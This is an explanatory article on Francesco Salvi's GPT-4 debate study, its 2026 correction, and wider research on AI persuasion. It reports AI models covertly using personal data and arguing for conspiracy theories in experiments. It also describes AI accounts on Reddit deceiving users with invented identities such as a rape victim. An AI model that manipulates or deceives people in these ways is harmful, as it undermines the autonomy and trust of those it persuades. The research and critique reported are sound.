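# Francesco Salvi's GPT-4 persuasion study and the debate over AI persuasion as a dangerous capability

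## The GPT-4 debate experiment and its 2026 correction

In May 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour* published an experiment in which 900 people in the United States held short written debates, some with another person and some with GPT-4, a large language model (LLM) from OpenAI. An LLM is an AI system that is trained on text and can write and converse. On average, people who debated GPT-4 when it had a few personal facts about them ended up closer to their opponent's view than people who debated another person. The website of Francesco Salvi, the study's first author, lists twenty news outlets that covered the result. In September 2026, Salvi and his coauthors corrected the article and withdrew one of its conclusions, that the personal facts had made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive.

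Salvi was then at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, and at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento, Italy. His co-authors were Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who now supervises his doctorate at Princeton, Riccardo Gallotti of the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, and Robert West, who heads EPFL's Data Science Lab. Earlier work had mostly compared texts by models with texts by people. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and his colleagues studied live exchanges, where each side answers the other, and asked whether a model can exploit what it knows about the person it is arguing with.

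Persuasion means changing someone's belief, opinion or action through communication. Manipulation is a narrower term for influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. The experiment measured only persuasion, so a participant's move towards GPT-4's side counted the same whether a good argument or a misleading one caused it. Personalization means tailoring an argument to facts known about the person addressed, and in politics it is usually called microtargeting.

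People who cite the study often merge the claim that AI persuades better than people do with the claim that personal data makes AI more persuasive. Testing the first claim requires comparing GPT-4 with human opponents, while testing the second requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the data. The study's headline number comes from comparing GPT-4 that had personal data with humans who did not, so a gap could come from either the AI or the data.

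### How the debates worked

The team recruited participants between December 2023 and April 2024 through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant first completed a survey about their gender, age, ethnicity, education level, employment status and political affiliation. Every five minutes, the software randomly assigned everyone who had finished the survey an opponent, a topic and a side to argue.

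The 30 topics included whether the penny should stay in circulation and whether the US should give Ukraine military aid. The researchers sorted them into low, medium and high strength of opinion, using ratings from a separate online panel. This sorting is somewhat suspect. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), the study's preprint, lists legal abortion as a low-strength topic and school uniforms as a high-strength one. The researchers also found that the groups matched the strength of participants' own opinions very poorly.

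Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before learning which side they would argue. They then had four minutes for an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Afterwards they rated their agreement again and guessed whether their opponent was a human or an AI. The researchers then told them the answer.

The preprint includes GPT-4's full instructions, which limited it to one or two sentences at each stage. In the personalized version, the prompt listed the six facts, marked political orientation as "important!", and told the model to "astutely use this information" to persuade its opponent. The prompt also forbade it to mention the facts or reveal that it had them.

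The opponent was either a human or GPT-4, with or without access to the personal facts, which made four kinds of debate. The team ran 150 debates of each kind, 50 per topic cluster, for a total of 600. In the personalized human debates, only one person saw the other's facts, and the team analyzed only the person whose facts were shown. The main results therefore cover 750 of the 900 participants.

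To measure persuasion, the researchers flipped the scores so that a higher number always means more agreement with the opponent's side. If someone assigned to defend school uniforms moves from 4 to 3 on the original scale, their flipped score rises from 2 to 3, a shift of one point towards the opponent.

### The results against human opponents

The main analysis estimates a person's odds of ending the debate higher on the flipped scale, given where they started. The baseline is the human debate with no personal facts. The 95% confidence interval is, by statistical convention, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data.

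| Opponent | Change in odds against the human baseline | 95% confidence interval | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | below 0.01 |
| GPT-4 without personal facts | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| Human with personal facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |

Only the top row is statistically significant at the usual cut-off of P < 0.05. The effect of personalized GPT-4 stayed significant in the low- and medium-strength topic clusters. In the high-strength cluster it was +64.2%, with an interval from −14.7% to +216.1%. That interval is too wide to show that people with strong views resist GPT-4 better, and the way the clusters were formed would make that conclusion unreliable anyway.

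An 81.2% rise in odds is a smaller percentage rise in probability. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, so "+81.2%" is an odds ratio of 1.812. If someone who debates a human has a 20% chance of ending up on the opponent's side, the odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Against GPT-4 with personal facts, the odds would be 1.812 times as high, or 0.453, which is a chance of 0.453/1.453, or about 31%. That would be an increase of 11 percentage points.

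The other famous number, 64.4%, is the same result in another form (1.812/2.812 = 0.644). Salvi and colleagues describe it as how often personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human, *given that the two were not equally persuasive*. Suppose two people start with the same opinion, and one debates personalized GPT-4 while the other debates a human, with the chances of persuasion from the example above, 31% and 20%. In about 25% of such pairs, only GPT-4's opponent is persuaded. In about 14%, only the human's opponent is, and in the remaining 61% the two outcomes are the same. GPT-4 is therefore more persuasive in 64.4% of the pairs that differ, but in only about a quarter of all pairs.

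So the figure does not mean that 64.4% of people changed their minds, or that GPT-4 beat humans in 64.4% of debates. Many summaries drop the condition. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, a press summary, described LLMs as "more persuasive than humans 64% of the time", and *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a 2026 journal article, repeats the 64.4% without the condition.

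In the 2024 preprint, which covers most of the same debates, people who debated another human moved a raw average of 0.22 points away from their opponent's position on the five-point scale, while those who debated personalized GPT-4 moved 0.14 points towards its position. The difference, 0.36 points, matches what the published article found with a simple linear regression (interval 0.12 to 0.60). But with 150 debates and a standard deviation of 1.18, the standard error on the 0.14-point shift is about 0.1, so that shift by itself is hard to distinguish from zero. Much of GPT-4's measured advantage comes from people moving away from human opponents, which they did not do on average with GPT-4.

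Salvi and colleagues suspect that debates pushed people away from their opponents because participants persuaded themselves. Everyone wrote an opening argument for an assigned side before reading anything from the opponent, and arguing for a position tends to make it look better. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, found this effect at international debating competitions, which also assign sides at random. Debaters grew more confident in their assigned position, and their factual beliefs shifted to fit it. Participants in all four of Salvi's conditions argued an assigned side, so self-persuasion shouldn't by itself create the gap between GPT-4 and humans. But it does mean that the experiment measured how well an opponent counteracts a person's own advocacy, rather than how well it wins over someone who is only listening.

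### The correction

Many readers took the original article's second result as its main finding. The article directly compared GPT-4 with and without personal data, reported P = 0.04, and concluded that the version with the data "strongly outperforms" the one without it. The preprint had reported the same P value a year earlier.

On 3 September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, attributed this to a calculation error. With the correct reference category, personalized GPT-4 raises the odds by 48.7% over GPT-4 without personalization, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and P = 0.07 (0.0678 before rounding). They acknowledge that this comparison cannot establish that personalization adds an advantage, and they advise caution in attributing the result to personalization "as opposed to the general persuasive capabilities of GPT-4". The 81.2% increase relative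 to human opponents is unchanged.

Personalized GPT-4 beat humans significantly and plain GPT-4 did not, but it is a well-known mistake to conclude from this that the personal facts made the difference. Andrew Gelman's blog post *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"* gives an example with two experiments. One finds an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, which is clearly significant. The other finds an effect of 10 with the same standard error, which is clearly not. The difference between them is 15, but its standard error is about 14, so chance could easily produce it. The only way to find out whether two effects differ is to test the difference. Salvi and colleagues ran that test from the start but got the wrong number from it.

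A P value of 0.07 also does not show that personalization has no effect. It means that if the personal facts made no difference and the model's other assumptions held, a gap at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland et al., 2016) lists "no effect" among the standard misreadings of a result above 0.05 and recommends looking at the estimate and its interval. Here the best estimate is still a sizeable benefit, with an interval from a very slight harm to more than double the odds. The evidence did not change much between P values of 0.04 and 0.07, and neither justified the phrase "strongly outperforms".

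The authors attribute the missed cut-off to small groups, which is plausible with 150 debates in each. But the small sample explains only why the interval is wide, not where the true value lies within it.

The wording of the debates also fits the more cautious reading. GPT-4's texts were more analytical and harder to read than the human ones, but its texts with and without personalization were very similar. In the original article, the researchers found this puzzling and guessed that GPT-4 had raised different issues with different people. That may be right, but after the correction there may also be less of a difference in persuasiveness to explain.

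### Did GPT-4 use the personal facts better than people did?

The correction also keeps the original claim that GPT-4 leveraged personal information "more effectively than humans". That claim requires a test of whether GPT-4 gained more from the information than humans did, and neither the article's main text nor the correction reports one.

The published numbers allow a rough comparison of how much personal facts about an opponent helped GPT-4 and human debaters. The facts multiplied GPT-4's odds by 1.487 and the human debaters' odds by 0.843, a ratio of 1.76. Because the two estimates come from separate sets of debates, their errors can be treated as independent, which gives an interval from about 1.0 to 3.1 and a borderline P value close to 0.05. Nearly a third of the gap, on the model's logarithmic scale, comes from human debaters doing worse with the facts than without them, a drop well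 within chance. The human debaters also had to read and use a stranger's profile under time pressure. The team's preregistered plan treated the condition in which humans received the facts as optional, to be run if resources allowed. "More effectively than humans" is a reasonable guess from these data, but it should not be treated as a finding.

The experiment gives decent support to the broader claim that AI persuades better than people, at least against amateurs in a timed debate, but only weak support to the claim people merge with it, that personal data makes AI more persuasive. GPT-4 without personal data did not significantly beat humans without it. But the same kind of rough calculation, averaged over both GPT-4 conditions and both human conditions, puts GPT-4's advantage at around 62% higher odds, with an interval from about 22% to 115%.

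Most public discussion took the opposite view. When the preprint came out, EPFL's *AI's new power of persuasion* quoted West, who was surprised by "the 82% number" and said of what a model could do with people's Facebook likes, "This is Cambridge Analytica on steroids." (Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy notorious for using Facebook data to target voters.) In Science Media Centre Spain's *In online debates, GPT-4 can be more persuasive than humans* (2025), the computer scientist David Losada noted the artificial setting and the biased sample but concluded that the model could use personal information to become more persuasive, which was a fair reading of what the article reported at the time.

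The misreading has outlived the correction. In October 2026 Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, described Salvi's result as "an 81.2% increase in the probability of persuasion with personalization". This takes odds for probability, and it credits personalization with the whole gap between an informed GPT-4 and an uninformed human. They then used the figure to decide how many participants their own experiment needed, and arrived at about 731. The corrected effect of personalization, +48.7%, would have called for roughly twice as many by the same method. (Neither number really suits their study, which compares ways of training a model and personalizes every model's text.)

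### Weaknesses of the design

About three in four participants who debated GPT-4 correctly guessed that they had faced an AI. In debates between humans, guesses were right 52% of the time, which is about chance. People who believed they had faced an AI also had 37.4% higher odds of moving further towards their opponent. The reason is unclear because participants guessed after the debate. They may have found it easier to concede a point to a machine, or they may have found the arguments unusually good and inferred that a machine had written them. Adjusting for the guess lowers the main effect only from +81.2% to +70.2%. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* provides better evidence because it reports an experiment that randomized the label. In that experiment, an LLM introduced as a human expert did about as well as one introduced as an AI.

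Salvi and colleagues name four limitations. The random assignment of sides most threatens the comparison with humans, because many human debaters had to defend something they did not believe, and half-hearted advocacy could make people look like worse persuaders than they are. Adding the opponent's prior opinion to the statistical model made no significant difference (P = 0.22). When the researchers kept only the debates in which the opponent argued for a view they already held, personalized GPT-4's advantage was, if anything, larger, at +122.8%. The interval on that figure runs from +6.2% to +367.3%, which supports the direction of the effect but leaves its size very uncertain.

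Time pressure is another problem, since people don't argue at their best with three minutes to type a rebuttal. GPT-4 was also somewhat constrained, because its instructions limited it to a sentence or two per stage, and the human debaters wrote more than it did.

The remaining two limitations concern how well the result generalizes. Anonymous debates with fixed stages are unlike most arguments online, which start and stop as people please and often involve people who know each other. Salvi and his coauthors therefore call the study a proof of concept and leave open how persuasive LLMs are "in the wild". The participants, including the human persuaders, were also paid volunteers from a single platform who knew that they were in an experiment. The persuaders GPT-4 outperformed were thus average Prolific workers, and the researchers suggest repeating the comparison with competitive debaters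 and people who work on political campaigns.

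## Personal data or quantity of argument: what makes AI persuasive

Salvi and colleagues thought that personal data could increase AI's persuasiveness much more than it did in their experiment. GPT-4 had only six demographic facts and a very simple instruction to use them. Someone who knew a target's personality or moral values, or who trained a model for the job, could probably get stronger effects. They would not need a survey, because software can infer many of these traits from Facebook likes and social media posts. Salvi and colleagues kept this argument in their correction.

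Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, question whether personal data makes AI more persuasive. Personalization helps only if different people respond to different arguments. If the best argument for a young Democrat is also the best one for an old Republican, personal data won't make a model more persuasive to either. The two researchers, both at the Oxford Internet Institute, suggest that AI persuades mainly through arguments that would work on nearly anyone. In later work with other colleagues, Hackenburg added that those arguments are strong mostly because of the amount of information in them. The dispute is still open, and *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026) listed results on both sides.

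### Experiments with and without personal data

Hackenburg and Margetts studied 8,587 people in the United States. Most read one message of about 200 words that GPT-4 had just written about one of four political issues, such as sanctions on China or support for NATO. GPT-4 had between one and nine correct facts about some readers, such as their age, religion and party, and either no facts or wrong ones about the others.

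Compared with people who read nothing, readers of tailored messages ended up 4.83 percentage points closer to the message's position, and readers of generic messages 6.20 points closer. That gap could easily be chance (P = 0.226), but it is the opposite of what people worried about microtargeting would expect. Extra facts did not clearly increase persuasion either, with an estimated gain of 0.13 points per fact (P = 0.20). Wrong facts seem to reduce it, since messages containing them moved readers only 3.12 points, about half as far as the generic messages did.

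One possible reason is that GPT-4 had a crude idea of what groups such as religious Democrats think, and relied on stereotypes. Another is that demographics are the wrong data. Teeny and Matz, who study personalized persuasion, made that objection in a published letter and argued for rich psychological profiles instead. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that their result does not rule out an advantage from tailoring, but pointed out that political campaigns have data on age, race and party, not personality scores. Some evidence supports the psychological approach. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that political ads matched to a reader's personality were still more persuasive when a pop-up warned people about the targeting.

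Salvi's debates also differ from single messages because a debater can read the other person's objections instead of guessing at them. Hackenburg and Margetts thought that personalization might help more in a conversation. It could also help less, because people reveal much about themselves as they argue, and a model can respond to that without a profile. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tested customized and interactive messages and found neither clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

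A much larger set of experiments tested personalization within conversations. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, and measured opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. Some models received the person's initial rating and written explanation of it. Others had extra training on such data plus nine facts about demographics and politics. Averaged over all methods, personal data added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point.

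This result counts against the view that richer profiles should help much more. Someone's own reasons for an opinion ought to be among the most useful things a persuader could know, but knowing them helped very little. The profiles did not include personality, though, so that part of Salvi's argument remains open. The result is also consistent with his data, since the corrected interval for personalization includes a gain this small.

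The evidence from donations is mixed. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, gave people a ten-cent bonus and showed them six short posts from cancer charities, some written by people and some by OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The personalized posts addressed the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity. In the first experiment, with 658 participants, personalized posts had no statistically significant advantage over generic ones. In the second, with 642, they did: a personalized post received 13.7% of the bonus on average, about a quarter of a cent more than the 11.1% a generic post received.

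But the researchers used the same GPT-4.5 posts in both experiments. They replaced only the human posts, using new ones by people writing to their own demographic group. So better tailoring by the model can't explain the gain in the second experiment. The new human posts may explain it, or one of the two results may be due to chance. Readers in the second experiment rated GPT-4.5's personalized and generic posts as almost equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7.

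### Information and its cost in accuracy

Most of the other things that Hackenburg and colleagues varied in their 2025 experiments mattered more than personal data:

| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Personal data | +0.43 |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training (projected) | +1.59 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, against a basic prompt | +2.29 |
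| Reward modelling, on open-source models | +2.32 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o, against the August 2024 version | +3.50 |

The last two rows concern post-training, the training a model gets after learning from a large body of general text. For reward modelling, the researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most, and used it to choose from at least twelve candidates at each turn. Reward modelling added only 0.63 points on commercial models, which had already been through a lot of post-training.

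Asking for facts and evidence made the models 27% more persuasive than the basic prompt, "Be as persuasive as you can". Asking for moral reframing, where the persuader appeals to the listener's own values, made them less persuasive than the basic prompt. These results fit poorly with theories that people resist facts and give way to appeals to their identity.

The changes that worked best also tended to raise the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness. The researchers did not assign the number of claims directly, and a prompt that produces more claims may also change other things that affect persuasion.

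The more persuasive versions were also less accurate. With the information prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model combining all the most persuasive settings would have an effect of 15.9 points. They estimated that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across conditions.

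The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up facts, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. A model pushed to produce dozens of facts may make false claims because it runs out of true ones.

### AI against paid and expert persuaders

Those experiments had no human persuaders, and the evidence on whether AI persuades better than people was unclear for a long time. In *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations, practically zero. But results varied widely between studies. Seven of the twelve estimates came from single messages, and five of those seven came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old when the search for studies ended in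 May 2025.

Salvi's human debaters also had no financial reason to win. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid their human persuaders for results. In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone, and the others chatted with a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

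Quiz takers chose the answer their persuader was assigned to argue for 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. Claude outperformed human persuaders by 3.5 percentage points when arguing for the right answer and by 10.3 when arguing for the wrong one. People who worked alone got 70% of questions right, while those Claude tried to mislead got 55%.

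Claude's lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each quiz question, apparently because people grew wary after catching Claude in a wrong answer. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 had no significant overall lead over the human persuaders from the first experiment (P = 0.073), though it was better than they were at misleading people.

Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders wrote 14, but word count no longer explained a significant part of Claude's lead when Liu and colleagues considered several features of the text together. The only significant feature was Claude's use of words of total certainty, such as "completely".

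The best evidence that quantity of argument makes AI persuasive comes from a study at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared recent models with increasingly skilled groups of people in text conversations about ten British policy questions. The table gives each group's effect on opinion, relative to a non-political chat, and the AI's lead over that group.

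| Human persuaders | Effect (percentage points) | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues themselves, had three weeks' notice and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They became only slightly more persuasive, and the improvement could be due to chance. In a separate experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

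An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that this difference explained the AI's lead, so they limited the AI to the debaters' pace and length. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to +1.6), and it made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

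This is good evidence that throughput matters, but weaker evidence that the number of claims is the reason. Coaching gave the debaters about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of around 4.6. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many and did no better. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or something else about long, instant replies was also helping the AI.

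Expressing total certainty doesn't seem to explain why the models in this study were persuasive, though that explanation fitted Claude's quiz performance. The models here used fewer words like "completely" than the human persuaders did.

### How GPT-4 won with a sentence or two

Volume cannot explain Salvi's result, because GPT-4, held to a sentence or two at a time, wrote less than the people it beat.

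The most plausible explanation is that GPT-4 faced weaker opponents. They were ordinary online workers with a few minutes to write, while the slowed-down AI faced coached debaters who had spent hours preparing. The coached debaters shifted opinion by 9.7 points, and the slowed-down AI tied with them, so its effect must have been close to that. The random online workers shifted opinion by 4.7 points, so the AI would probably have beaten them by about five points even without its advantage in volume.

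That is an inference across studies, because the random workers and the slowed-down AI took part in separate experiments. Salvi's debates also used an older model, American participants and a stricter format. If the inference is right, a model that has to be brief can already out-argue an average person, and it needs to produce more argument only against experts. The inference does not show how much the personal data contributed to GPT-4's win.

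Brevity might also make personal data more useful. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that making many claims may work partly because one of them is likely to be the argument a given person is most receptive to. A persuader can try several arguments in 300 words but has to pick one if it has only two sentences, and a profile could help it choose. Both sides could then be right about their own experiments, but the charity posts, which were also very short, offer little support for this explanation.

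AI may also be persuasive because people argue with it less. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An LLM wrote all the replies, but some people believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant. Those who thought they faced an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people described an AI's position as fixed in advance, which would make arguing seem pointless.

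Most of the people who debated GPT-4 recognized it as an AI, so some of them may have argued less hard. Salvi's format required everyone to write a rebuttal, but it couldn't make them try hard. Reduced effort probably explains a small part of GPT-4's lead at most, because adjusting for people's guesses about their opponent barely reduced that lead, and labeling the chatbot as an AI made little difference in the conspiracy-belief dialogues.

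Tomaino's finding also makes the throughput test harder to interpret. Participants rated the slowed-down AI 7.5 points more human-like than the unrestricted one. If people argue harder against a partner who seems human, then part of the AI's lost advantage came from that resistance rather than from the shorter messages.

### The experiment that would settle the dispute

None of these experiments isolates the effect of personal data, which Salvi's personalized condition was meant to test. Isolating it would require randomly assigning participants to the same model with or without their data, and fixing the length of replies because a model with a profile might write more. Running the comparison with both two-sentence and 300-word replies would show whether personal data matter more when replies are short. Some participants should also get a model with their personality profile, since Salvi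 and colleagues expected larger gains from that information.

The sample size needed depends on the smallest gain the researchers want to detect. Judging by the precision that Salvi and colleagues got from 150 debates per group, about 350 per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a true 48.7% increase in the odds, their corrected estimate for personalization. Detecting a gain of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale would take far more, roughly 19,000 to 34,000 conversations per group, if people's final ratings typically fall 15 to 20 points away from what their starting ratings predict, which is a guess. That is a large sample, but the 2025 experiments had 76,977 participants, and this one would need no human persuaders.

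## Whether the effects last and appear outside experiments

Salvi and colleagues asked participants for their opinion before the debate and again right after it, but did not follow up. The study, which they called a proof of concept, can't show whether anyone still held the new opinion a week later, or whether GPT-4 could have had the same influence on people who hadn't signed up for a debate.

Some researchers think experiments like this show that AI persuasion will soon affect public life. After their AI beat elite debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that it remains to be seen "how, where, and on whose behalf" people will use it, as quoted in Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Others think the experiments overstate the danger because participants must first agree to a persuasive conversation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs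 of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most of this research measures attitudes under "enforced exposure". *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that lasting shifts in public opinion will stay difficult even if everyone uses AI, because most people will still consume little political news.

### How long a change of mind lasts

The best-known evidence of lasting change concerns conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers describe a conspiracy theory they accepted and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. MIT Sloan explained in its account of the study that people often believe the same theory for different reasons, so a standard rebuttal can miss the argument that matters to a particular person.

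The strength of people's belief fell by about 20% on average, so someone who started at 80 out of 100 would typically end at about 64 and still be a believer. The effect was still there two months later.

In 2026 *Science* attached a warning to its 2024 study of AI chatbots debunking conspiracy theories. The researchers had found that their analysis did not apply the screening rules as the article described them, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, they sent the journal a corrected analysis and reported that the results match the originals in direction, significance and substantive size. *Science* is evaluating it. The notice is neither a retraction nor a correction. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help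 debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the finding in two experiments. The exact figures are provisional, but the effect is probably real.

Political opinions seem to revert faster. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from one of their 2025 experiments a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. This may be because people keep hearing new arguments from both sides of a policy debate, whereas evidence that has been refuted is unlikely to regain its force. Salvi's participants mostly argued about policy, so these British figures are the better guide to how long GPT-4's influence on them lasted.

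*Just the Facts* (2026), a follow-up to the conspiracy study, tested why the dialogues work. Telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument sharply weakened the effect. Asking it to be brief halved the length of its replies and cut the number of claims by about a third, with no credible loss of persuasion. Warning people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference.

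### Talking people into conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same method could also increase belief in conspiracy theories. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. The table shows how far belief moved in the direction the AI argued for, on a scale from 0 to 100.

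| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, but telling it to be accurate cut the misleading effect by roughly two-thirds and left the debunking effect about the same. In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was told to promote a theory accurately, it failed to do so, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. In the rest, it still misled people somewhat by choosing true facts that supported the wrong conclusion, so a fact-checker going claim by claim would find little to object to.

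GPT-5.2, which the researchers tested alongside the last three models in the table, mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories even when allowed to invent evidence. People assigned to be misled by it ended up 14 points less convinced.

Nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted. For ethical reasons, the researchers immediately corrected every misled participant in a second conversation that rebutted the AI's false claims. In the first experiment, this left participants' belief about 6 points below where it had started. The result is encouraging, but in ordinary life a correction may come months later or never.

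The researchers also asked people to draft a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After a debunking conversation, the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After a conversation promoting the theory, it rose by 4 to 9 points with Claude, Gemini and Grok, but none of those increases was statistically significant. People may therefore keep a new conspiracy belief largely to themselves, which would slow its spread. However, nobody in the study actually published their post.

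### The secret experiment on Reddit

Everyone in these studies knew they were taking part in research. Researchers at the University of Zurich wanted to test AI on people who did not know, and chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its writer a "delta".

Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team's accounts commented on 1,061 posts without revealing that AI had written the comments. The software randomly gave each post one of three treatments. In the generic version, the models saw only the post. In the personalized version, they also saw the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the person's last 100 posts and comments. The third version used a model trained on comments that had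 earned deltas. For each post, the software generated 16 drafts, and an AI judge picked the one to post.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's draft paper, reports success rates of 18% for personalized comments, 17% for generic ones and 9% for those from the specially trained model. The rate for human commenters was 3%. The team estimated that the personalized comments outperformed 99% of the forum's regular users.

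The forum's members had not consented to the experiment. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The team said a researcher had checked every comment for harm, but *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments, reports that the team had told at least some of the models to disregard ethical implications. The researchers informed the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. In their post, preserved in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the moderators said they would have refused permission.

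The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject's importance justified it. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the moderators complained to the university, whose ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning. The commission would not block publication because it considered the project's insights important and the risks minimal. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong" and announced formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit also banned the accounts. The university then promised to investigate and to review its approval process, and it told Engadget that the researchers had decided not to publish (*Researchers secretly experimented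 on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, 2025).

Salvi and his co-authors were not involved in the Zurich experiment, though the Zurich researchers cited the Salvi team's preprint as earlier work. The participants in Salvi's study had consented to take part in a study.

The draft's numbers are weak evidence that AI persuades better than people. It was not peer reviewed, but its other problems are more serious. The team randomly assigned posts to different AI treatments, but not to AI or human commenters. Its 3% baseline is the rate at which ordinary replies earned deltas, including hastily written ones, while each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts. Awarding a delta is also a public courtesy, not only a report of a changed mind. Some of the AI's success may also have come from manipulating people with invented life stories.

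The team also excluded every post that someone later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061. If people who found the replies unconvincing were more likely to delete their posts, the success rates are too high. Counting every deleted post as a failure would cut the personalized and generic rates to about 8%, assuming that deletions were spread evenly. That would still be higher than the human rate of 3%, which might also fall if deleted posts were counted the same way.

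The comparison between personalized and generic comments is more trustworthy because assignment was random. The gap of about one percentage point could easily be due to chance, so there is no sign that the profiles helped, even in the experiment that critics most often condemned for profiling people.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A better test of covert persuasion appeared in November 2026. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without saying it was trying to persuade them. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

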